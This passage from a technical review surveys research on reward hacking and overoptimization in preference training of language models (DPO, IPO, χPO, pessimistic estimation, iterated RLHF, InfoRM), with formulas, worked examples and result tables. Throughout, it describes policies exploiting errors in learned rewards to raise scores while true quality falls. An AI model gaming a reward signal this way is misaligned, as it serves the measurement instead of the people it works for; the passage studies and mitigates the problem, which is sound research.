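The slow growth is well supported, but the exact formula is less certain, since log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same model. The test also doesn't confirm the theory's mechanism. Nobody had compared any answers to the 128 new prompts, yet the reward models raised true reward on those prompts, so they must have generalized from other answers. Since the dataset grew only by adding prompts, the results don't show what 300,000 comparisons on a few prompts would achieve.

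### Coverage everywhere or only nearby

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO needs data with global coverage, meaning that, for some constant C, no policy it could learn makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. They assume that the compared answers come from the reference policy and that the learned reward is accurate on average for those answers.

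Their counterexample resembles the earlier one with y1, y2 and y3, but here the reference policy never produces y3. Suppose DPO learns an implicit reward that is 0.1 too low for both y1 and y2. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the comparisons can't reveal the error. But the error multiplies both probabilities by exp(−0.1/β), and the lost probability goes to y3. That is 9.5% of the probability at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. The KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite because that policy never produces y3.

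Song and colleagues prove that IPO, which uses a squared loss, fails in a similar way. But a real language model gives every text some probability, so the divergence would be large rather than infinite. If the reference policy produced y3 once in a billion tries, the divergence at β = 0.1 would be about 12.

A method that measures the KL divergence on its own samples would detect the shift to y3. Song and colleagues show that if every learned reward lies between −R and R, the policy that maximizes the learned reward minus the KL penalty has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference policy. The data then need to cover only policies within that limit. Developers often clip or normalize rewards, but fully minimizing the logistic loss can make the learned rewards infinite, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

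Even with bounded rewards, the required coverage can be hard to achieve. In the earlier example, where an odd answer's share rose from one in a million to more than 99%, the KL divergence is only about 14, well below the limit of 40 for R = 2 and β = 0.1. A policy can therefore stay within the limit and still almost always produce an answer that the data hardly cover.

Song and colleagues also give a case in which DPO correctly favours an unseen answer. Three equally likely answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the best one is missing from the dataset. Suppose raters compare only the first two and prefer the second. Training then shifts weight from the first feature to the second, and a shift of 1 changes the three probabilities from 33% each to 9%, 24% and 67%. The second answer becomes less likely even though raters preferred it, but the unseen third answer is the best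 if quality really depends on these features in this way.

The proposed remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is measured on answers that the current policy generates, which need no labels. The table shows results on summaries of Reddit posts after one pass through the data, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
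|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, HyPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before preference training. On summaries, it still did worse than PPO had in earlier work. The results fit the theory, though the difference for the smaller summary model is less than two standard deviations across its three runs. Because HyPO improves regularization without adding information about quality, its gains show that part of DPO's problem is where it applies the penalty.

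### The same answers in a different order

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares training on a fixed dataset with training on answers that the policy writes as it learns, using IPO's squared loss for both. In the online version, a preference model trained on the fixed dataset labels the new answers, so neither version has more information from the original rater, which is simulated by a model with 11 billion parameters.

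On four datasets, true quality rose and then fell with both online and offline training, but online training reached a higher peak and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The result is more convincing because the researchers tuned the offline runs but used a single setting for the online ones.

One experiment tested whether online training benefits from a wider range of answers by saving all the comparisons from an online run and training a new policy on them offline. Training on the comparisons in their original order reproduced the online result. When the order was random, the policy did little better than one trained on the original offline data, except on a dataset of chat comparisons, where it came close to the online result. Both orders contain the same comparisons, so overall coverage can't explain the difference.

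A plausible explanation is that training requires comparisons between answers the policy is likely to generate at that point in training. The earlier analysis of the squared loss showed that the loss's regularizing term has the same gradient as a KL penalty only when the compared answers come from the current policy. Shuffling breaks this condition, but light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the condition only has to hold approximately.

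Better answers alone didn't help. When Tang and colleagues trained offline on pairs written by the final online policies, which were very good, the win rate stayed low. Pairs that resembled the starting policy's own answers worked better. Reward hacking still occurred with online training. As the policy moved away from the original data, the preference model became less accurate on the policy's answers, which may partly explain why quality eventually declined.

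*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) argues that on-policy sampling and pushing down the probability of losing answers help for a shared reason. Both make training mode-seeking, so it concentrates probability on some good answers instead of spreading it over all of them. On this account, on-policy data affect how training shifts the policy's probabilities as well as what the policy learns about quality.

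### Repeated rounds of labelling

The online runs of Tang and colleagues never returned to the original rater. Developers can do so by labelling the latest policy's answers, training a new reward model and optimizing again. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to k such rounds, without testing it:

true reward = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

They assume that each round continues from the previous policy and that a and b stay the same. At a fixed d, the second round then adds 0.69 · b · d and the fourth adds only 0.29 · b · d.

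*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a simulated rater. In each round, the latest 410-million-parameter policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the rater, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, chose between them. The learned reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters.

After one round, true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the initial policy. This held even when the researchers trained the reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, so fresh answers helped without a larger dataset. Combining the comparisons from all four rounds worked best. But the experiment had no control with 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy, so it doesn't show how much of that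 further gain came from quantity alone.

Policies that continued from the previous round's policy, as Gao and colleagues' formula assumes, had already overoptimized and didn't recover. Their average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. New comparisons can correct a reward model without repairing a policy that training on an earlier reward model has damaged.

Most methods improved little after the third round, and Wolf and colleagues still found some overoptimization after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of learned and true rewards diverged again once the policy had moved far enough. Fresh labels delayed reward hacking and made it less severe, but didn't end it. The simulated rater had no biases relative to the true reward, whereas human raters may repeat their biases in every round.

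### The source of the pairs and the loss

The rejection-sampling study by Liu and colleagues varies the loss and the data together. It uses three sources of pairs:

- Human pairs: the original human comparisons of answers from several models.
- Initial-policy pairs: answers from the initial policy, labelled by an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on the human comparisons.
- Selected pairs: answers that imitate samples from the best KL-regularized policy, with labels from the same reward model.

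To obtain the selected pairs, Liu and colleagues sample 64 answers from the initial policy and keep 8. They accept an answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its learned reward and r_max is the highest learned reward among the remaining candidates. They use β = 0.5, so an answer whose reward is 1 below r_max has a 14% chance of acceptance on each pass.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which a language model preferred the trained policy's answer to the dataset's target answer.

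| Loss | Summaries: human pairs | Summaries: initial-policy pairs | Summaries: selected pairs | Dialogue: human pairs | Dialogue: initial-policy pairs | Dialogue: selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 67.7 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 24.0 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Hinge, with reference policy | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 22.9 | 36.0 | 38.6 |
| Hinge, no reference policy | 60.5 | 67.3 | 69.3 | 15.7 | 30.7 | 32.6 |

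Replacing the human pairs with selected pairs adds 4 to 9 points on summaries and 16 to 17 on dialogue. As long as the gap still includes the reference policy, switching between the logistic and hinge losses changes the result by 0.6 to 3.6 points. The source of the pairs therefore appears to matter much more than the choice of loss.

But the human pairs differ from the others in their labels and prompts as well as in who wrote the answers. The initial-policy pairs and selected pairs share a labeller, and the difference between them is only 1.4 to 2.8 points, about the same as the effect of the loss. Most of the large gain on dialogue comes from replacing human pairs with initial-policy pairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the new answers from that of the new labeller.

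Among policies trained with the logistic loss, human raters also chose the one trained on selected pairs most often, in 48% of cases for summaries and 31% for dialogue. For summaries, however, they chose the policy trained on human pairs more often than the one trained on initial-policy pairs (21% to 10%), whereas the language model had ranked these two in the opposite order.

Selected pairs did not prevent reward hacking either. On summaries, the hinge loss without a reference policy had the highest win rate of all the combinations, 93.4%, according to the reward model that labelled its pairs, but the separate language-model judge rated it below the other two losses on the same pairs.

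### Ratings as richer labels

Labels can also record how much better the winner is. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add a rating gap to each pair, which is the winner's rating minus the loser's. One of their methods, ML-RDPO, keeps DPO's logistic loss and adds a squared term:

log(1 + exp(−gap)) + (rating gap − gap)² / (2V)

V is the assumed variance of the errors in the rating gaps, so a small V gives the ratings more influence. The squared term resembles IPO's loss, but each pair has its own target gap instead of a shared target of 1.

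Ratings can correct an unlucky label. Suppose C wins its only comparison with A, but accurate ratings put A above C by 1. With V = 1, this loss is lowest when A's reward is 0.40 above C's, so the order is right and the gap is finite. RDPO, another method from the same paper, subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the logistic loss. This shifts the loss curve sideways but doesn't give it a minimum, so a single label can still drive the gap to infinity.

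Viano and colleagues also expect training with ratings to need less data. The known guarantee for DPO contains the factor exp(4R)/N, where R is the maximum reward and N is the number of comparisons, so raising R by 1 requires at least 55 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Ratings directly give the size of even a large gap in reward between two responses. Viano and colleagues prove guarantees without the exponential factor if the ratings are accurate enough.

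RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting models across three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. ML-RDPO came second, ahead of DPO, IPO and a method that uses only ratings. These win rates measure final quality and don't show whether true reward would still decline under stronger optimization. The ratings also cover only answers already in the comparisons, so they can correct the gap between A and C but provide no information about D.

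## Whether distrusting sparse data removes reward hacking

New comparisons and ratings give a learner more information about quality. A pessimistic learner keeps the comparisons it has and assigns lower value to answers, or whole policies, that those comparisons hardly cover. Pessimism can therefore be used to test the competing explanations. If a method uses the same data and logistic loss as the ordinary method, adds only pessimism, and provably succeeds where the ordinary method fails, then the loss alone cannot have caused the failure.

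### A confidence penalty on the same estimate

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved a result of this kind in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, before their work on data smoothing. They model the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, r(y) = θ · φ(y), and estimate the weights θ by minimizing the logistic loss, which is the same as maximizing likelihood. They assume that feature vectors have length at most L and weight vectors have length at most B, so rewards lie between −LB and LB. The learner considers only weight vectors within the limit B.

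The method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, first records how the compared answers differ. For each comparison, let x be the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, and let Σ be the average of x·xᵀ over the n comparisons. The pessimistic value of a policy π is then

value(π) = θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π − v)‖

f = c · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

Here θ̂ is the ordinary estimate, φ_π is the average feature vector of π's answers, and v is a fixed reference vector, which the method needs because comparisons determine only differences in reward. In the penalty, d is the number of features, δ is the permitted chance of failure, c is a constant, γ is a constant that depends on the reward bound, and λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible. The penalty is large when φ_π differs from v in ways that the compared answers rarely differed from each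 other.

In the example where A beats B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and C wins its only comparison with A, each response has its own feature. If v is A's feature vector and λ is negligible, the penalty for B or C is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of its comparisons with A, so C's penalty is about 32 times B's. Suppose the penalty is 2/√m and the reward bound holds C's learned reward at 1 above A's. The pessimistic rewards are then 0 for A, −1.06 for B and −1 for C, which puts A first, although the estimate θ̂ still ranks C first.

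Without the bound, C's learned reward would be infinitely far above A's, and no finite penalty could put A first. This may explain why the pessimistic method failed in the later smoothing simulations. For response D, which was never compared, the penalty is at least c · B however small λ is, so it remains comparable to the range of possible rewards.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times the best policy's penalty. The comparisons therefore only need to cover one good policy. They also prove that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage.

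Their Theorem 3.9 compares ordinary and pessimistic learning on a problem with four responses. For any number of comparisons n above one, a policy that picks the response with the highest learned reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimated weights became accurate for the compared pairs, but only the pessimistic policy approached the best true reward.

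Both policies used the same estimate from the same logistic loss, so the failure came from trusting that estimate where coverage was poor. This is strong evidence that the loss alone is not enough to cause reward hacking, at least when the rewards are bounded.

### What the logistic loss still costs

The constant γ is the smallest curvature of the logistic loss over the permitted gaps, which can be as large as 2LB:

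γ = 1/(2 + exp(−2LB) + exp(2LB))

The lemma has LB in the exponents, but its proof gives 2LB. The guarantee depends on γ²n, so when γ falls, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to 1/γ² to keep the guarantee the same.

| Reward bound LB | Largest gap | 1/γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 2 | 4 | 57 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 6 | 405 | 164,000 |

Agarwal and colleagues blame this flatness for the collapse of DPO, and pessimism doesn't remove it. Part of the difficulty would remain under any loss if Bradley-Terry holds, because at a gap of 6 the worse answer wins only about once in 400 comparisons. Even with a few hundred labels on the pair, it is hard to tell whether the gap is 5 or 7.

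The guarantee also requires fixed features, but training a neural reward model usually changes its features. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound has a term that doesn't shrink as the data grow, and they acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They suggest that the KL penalty can serve as a practical form of pessimism because it keeps the policy close to text the data cover.

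### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty grows too slowly to do this job. Suppose that the compared answers come from the reference policy and that the learned gaps have a root-mean-square error of ε on them. For another policy π, the error in its average learned reward, relative to the reference policy's, can be roughly as large as √C_π · ε, where

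C_π = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y from π

The reference policy has a C_π of 1. The policy in the earlier example, which almost always gives a one-in-a-million odd answer, has a C_π of almost a million. Its reward error could therefore be about 1,000 times ε, even though its KL divergence is only about 14.

A penalty of β · C_π would eventually outgrow the possible error, √C_π · ε. However far the policy moves, the error could never exceed that penalty by more than ε²/(4β). The KL divergence is at most log C_π, and √C_π · ε − β · log C_π has no upper limit, so the possible error eventually outgrows the KL penalty at any β.

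Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), therefore adds the χ² divergence, which equals (C_π − 1)/2. It keeps the KL term for a technical reason. The χ² penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and the reward is then no longer recoverable from the policy. With both terms, and with z = π(y)/π_ref(y), the best policy satisfies

r(y) = β · (z + log z) + constant

χPO replaces the log z in DPO with z + log z. For small z, the logarithm dominates and the two methods behave alike. For large z, the linear term dominates, so making a rare answer ten times as likely requires nearly ten times the reward. χPO also limits the reward gap to a fixed range, but it trains on the same logistic loss as DPO.

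The next table gives the best policy's probability for the odd answer, whose learned reward is 2 too high.

| β | KL penalty | KL and χ² penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.002% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.02% |

The added term hardly interferes where coverage is good. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and their learned rewards differ by 1, the χPO solution at β = 0.1 gives the higher-scoring one 99.97% of the time. The term would also block the construction with heavy-tailed reward errors, where raising a probability from 10^−12 to 1% produces a KL divergence of only 0.22 but a C_π of about 100 million.

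Apart from a constant factor, the proof bounds χPO's shortfall from any target policy π* by the sum of three terms:

- estimation error: V · e^(2R) · √(C_π* · log(M/δ)/n)
- bias: β · C_π*
- overoptimization: V² · e^(4R) · log(M/δ)/(βn)

R is the upper limit on the true reward, V limits the gaps between implicit rewards, and M is the number of policies the learner considers. A larger β keeps the policy farther from the target, and a smaller one lets it exploit more errors. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best β from data. Only the target's coverage appears in the bound, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy it could learn. The bound still has a factor exponential in R, which they regard as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

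### A rare response with the wrong reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses to one prompt. The reference policy gives a safe response probability 1/2, two rare responses 1/(2n) each, and a worthless response the rest. The safe response has a true reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other has 0, but the learner isn't told which. It has only two candidate reward functions, one for each possibility.

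For large n, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in any of the n comparisons. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, so the learner may choose the wrong one. When this happens with n = 1,000, the closed-form solutions give these average true rewards, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy.

| β | KL penalty | KL and χ² penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
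| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.49 |

Since both columns use the same wrong reward function, changing the regularizer is enough to prevent the collapse. In this simple case, DPO also avoids the collapse if β is well chosen, reaching 0.47 at a β of about 0.15. Huang and colleagues give a more complex construction in which no β works for DPO, but Rashidinejad and Tian's objection about untrained parameters applies to it.

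The language-model test used TL;DR summaries, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

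χPO tolerates weak regularization and long training far better than DPO. At each method's best setting, however, the difference of 0.7 points is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1. χPO also kept the policy much closer to the reference policy at the same β, so the table has the same weakness as the comparisons of DPO and IPO at equal β. The fall from 56.5% to 48.0% after four passes shows that χPO reduces the decline without eliminating it.

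### From a worst-case reward to a supervised term

A pessimistic learner can also look for a policy that does well under the worst reward function compatible with the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turn this idea into a small addition to DPO. In the notation used here, the problem is to find the policy π that maximizes the lowest value, over reward functions r, of

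logistic loss of r + η · [average r under π − average r under a baseline − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

The loss term rules out reward functions that fit the comparisons badly, and η sets how much pessimism to apply. A reward function can give a low reward to an answer that appears in no comparison without increasing the loss, so a policy gains nothing in the worst case by moving to such answers. The baseline is a distribution of answers that the data cover well.

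Three steps make the problem practical:

1. Reverse the order, so that the learner picks r first and then the best policy for it.
2. Use the closed-form best policy for r. The expression in brackets becomes β · log Z minus the average of r under the baseline.
3. Write r(y) as β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. The terms in log Z cancel.

What remains, apart from a constant, is

DPO loss − η · β · average of log π(y) over baseline answers

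The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes the baseline answers more likely. Developers can use either the winning answers in the dataset or answers from the initial model as the baseline.

Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and in the only comparison, the first beats the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has no probability, however the policy divides its output between the other two, so the policies (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0) have the same loss. Adding a term that rewards the winner's log probability makes (1, 0, 0) the only policy with the lowest loss.

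The supervised term also helps with some unlucky labels. In Rashidinejad and Tian's Type I problem, with N = 1,000 and β = 1, the bad response C wins its only comparison with A. Averaged over the dataset, the supervised term pushes C's score up for that one win but pushes it down for taking probability from about 1,000 other winners. Any weight on the term above roughly 0.0035 lowers C's score from 1 to 0, which restores the best available policy. The choice of baseline matters, because a heavily weighted term that imitates the uniform reference policy would leave C with a third of the probability. The policy's true reward would then be about 0.49, compared with 0.42 for DPO and 0.58 for the best policy.

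If C is a good response that loses its only comparison, the supervised term on winners makes the problem worse, because C is never a winner. Rashidinejad and Tian's result on Type II reward hacking therefore holds for DPO with a supervised term of any weight.

Liu and colleagues prove that their method competes with any policy that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues object that the proof requires a convex set of policies, which language models don't provide. Convexity justifies the first of the three steps, and the four-response example shows what goes wrong without it. A learner that considers both reward functions at once prefers the safe response, which is worth 0.5 under either. After the reversal, the learner must first choose one reward function. A supervised term that imitates the reference policy can't help it choose, because the policies that result from the two functions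 give the reference policy's answers the same average log probability. The learner may then choose the wrong function and learn to give the rare response, which is worthless.

Liu and colleagues report that their objective did better than DPO on the benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 for two series of 7-billion-parameter chat models. The probability of preferred answers also fell less during training with their objective.

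### When the data come from another model

χPO measures uncertainty by distance from the reference policy. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that its guarantee therefore assumes that the reference policy wrote the compared answers. Many developers use existing datasets with answers from other models.

In Rashidinejad and Tian's Type I problem, the reference policy gives C a third of the probability, but C appears in only one comparison on average. C is therefore close to the reference policy but still highly uncertain. For β up to 1/3, χPO makes C as likely as A, as DPO does. If both answers in each comparison had come from the reference policy, C would have appeared in more than half of the pairs, and one lucky win would have had little effect. Rashidinejad and Tian acknowledge that the two results are consistent.

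Their own method, POWER, combines a worst-case reward with a regularizer that contains no reference policy. The regularizer is Guiaşu's weighted entropy, in which each response has a weight w(y):

H_w(π) = −Σ w(y) · π(y) · log π(y)

Maximizing average reward plus β · H_w(π) gives a policy whose implicit reward gap between y and y′ is

β · [w(y) · (log π(y) + 1) − w(y′) · (log π(y′) + 1)]

With equal weights, this is DPO's gap without the reference policy. Weighting each answer by one over its length would give average log probabilities per token, as in SimPO, plus a small correction. Since the regularizer doesn't penalize the policy for moving away from the initial model, POWER can learn from answers that the data cover well but the initial model rarely gives. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER is competitive with the best policy that the data cover.

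Pessimism of this kind does not protect a good initial model from unlucky labels, because it avoids barely covered answers even when they are good. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore add dynamic labels, which resemble those in iterative data smoothing. With a soft label, the logistic loss widens a gap at a rate proportional to the label minus σ(gap), so a pair loses its influence as its label approaches σ(gap). They design the updates to make this happen for untrustworthy pairs, which keeps the policy closer to the initial model on those answers.

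POWER-DL beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard. The tests included an existing preference dataset and new data sampled from the initial model. POWER-DL also maintained or improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while DPO and SimPO sometimes became much less accurate. POWER-DL combines pessimism with a new regularizer and changes to the labels, so these gains don't show how much pessimism contributed.

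### Ensembles and outliers

With a separately trained reward model, developers need an estimate of how uncertain each score is. One way to get it is to train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The score is then the lowest of their rewards, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as showing that such ensembles can reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the models in an ensemble share errors.

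Shared errors limit the benefit considerably. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally good answers, the highest learned reward exceeds the true one by about 3.2 on average. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces this excess to 1.4. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the excess is still 2.5. A penalty for disagreement between the models can't remove the common error because it is the same in all of them.

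By the same reasoning, an ensemble can protect against D but may not protect against C. D was never compared, so members trained from different starting points can give it very different rewards, and their disagreement reveals the uncertainty. But if every member trains on C's lucky win over A, they may all rank C first.

Miao and colleagues use a single reward model, InfoRM, and look for unusual answers in its internal representation. They train this representation with an information bottleneck, which keeps information that predicts the preference labels and discards other information about the text. In the representation, answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking stood out from the initial model's ordinary answers. They found this pattern across four language models and 15 datasets.

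They measure how unusual an answer is by its Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the ordinary answers vary in each direction:

distance = √((h − m)ᵀ · S^(−1) · (h − m))

Here h represents the answer, and m and S are the mean and covariance of the initial model's answers. The formula closely resembles the penalty in pessimistic maximum likelihood, but it uses S in place of Σ, which describes the differences between the answers that raters compared. An answer can therefore count as typical under InfoRM even if raters compared few answers like it.

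During reinforcement learning, Miao and colleagues subtract a penalty based on this distance, and they prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the learned space. They also calculate how probable each answer's distance would be if the initial model's answers followed a normal distribution, and track the share of answers for which this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. Developers can use a rise in that share to decide when to stop training.

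### Caution in best-of-n sampling

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism when a model answers a prompt, without training the policy further. They train a small network to predict a hidden layer of the reward model, using ordinary answers from the language model. The prediction tends to be poor for unusual answers, so the squared prediction error serves as the uncertainty:

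score = learned reward − λ · squared prediction error

The name reverses "curiosity", a method in reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for reaching situations where such a network predicts badly.

The experiment used answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and counted an answer as good only if it was correct. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also tested it on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). The table shows percentage accuracy at the best number of samples and at 512 samples.

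| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BBH-Hard, best | BBH-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 7.7 points as the number of samples grew. Adding the penalty reduced the fall to 1.5 points. The predictor's target also mattered. When Yu and colleagues used a random network as the target instead of the reward model's hidden layer, accuracy at 512 samples did not exceed 74.9% at any penalty strength.

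On MATH-500 and BBH-Hard, the penalty alone, which selects the most typical answer, did better than the penalty combined with the reward model. The experiment confirms that unusual answers cause much of the damage, but part of the improvement comes from typical answers to these problems being correct more often. The same rule could be less useful in open-ended writing, where the best answer may be unusual.

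### Rejected improvements and confident errors

Pessimism can guarantee only that the learned policy is nearly as good as a policy the data cover. If the odd answer with a learned reward of 2 really is that much better than the rest, the χPO solution at β = 0.1 still gives it only 18 times in a million. No one can tell from the comparisons alone whether the high reward is correct or a mistake.

How often pessimism rejects a good unseen answer depends on how it measures coverage. In Song and colleagues' three-answer example, nobody compared the third answer, which differs from the first in the same direction as the second does, but by twice as much. Pessimistic maximum likelihood therefore gives the third answer twice the second's learned advantage over the first and twice its penalty. If the second answer's advantage exceeds its penalty, the method picks the third, which a rule that rejects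 every unseen answer would miss.

The guarantees also depend on the assumption that a single score explains the raters' choices. Huang and colleagues drop this assumption and construct two problems in which the data cover a good policy well. A good policy here is one that no other policy beats more than half the time, and it gives no response more than twice as often as that response appears in the data. Every learning method still has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of the two problems, however many comparisons it receives.

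Biased labels are even harder for a pessimistic learner, because they can produce an error with very little uncertainty. Suppose, as before, that raters choose a long answer over a better short one 60% of the time. With 25 comparisons, the learned gap in favour of the long answer is typically 0.41, with a standard error of about the same size, so a penalty of one standard error roughly cancels the wrong preference. With a million comparisons, the standard error is 0.002, and even a penalty of five standard errors leaves a gap of 0.40. InfoRM has the same limitation, because its representation keeps whatever predicts the labels, including length if raters favour it.
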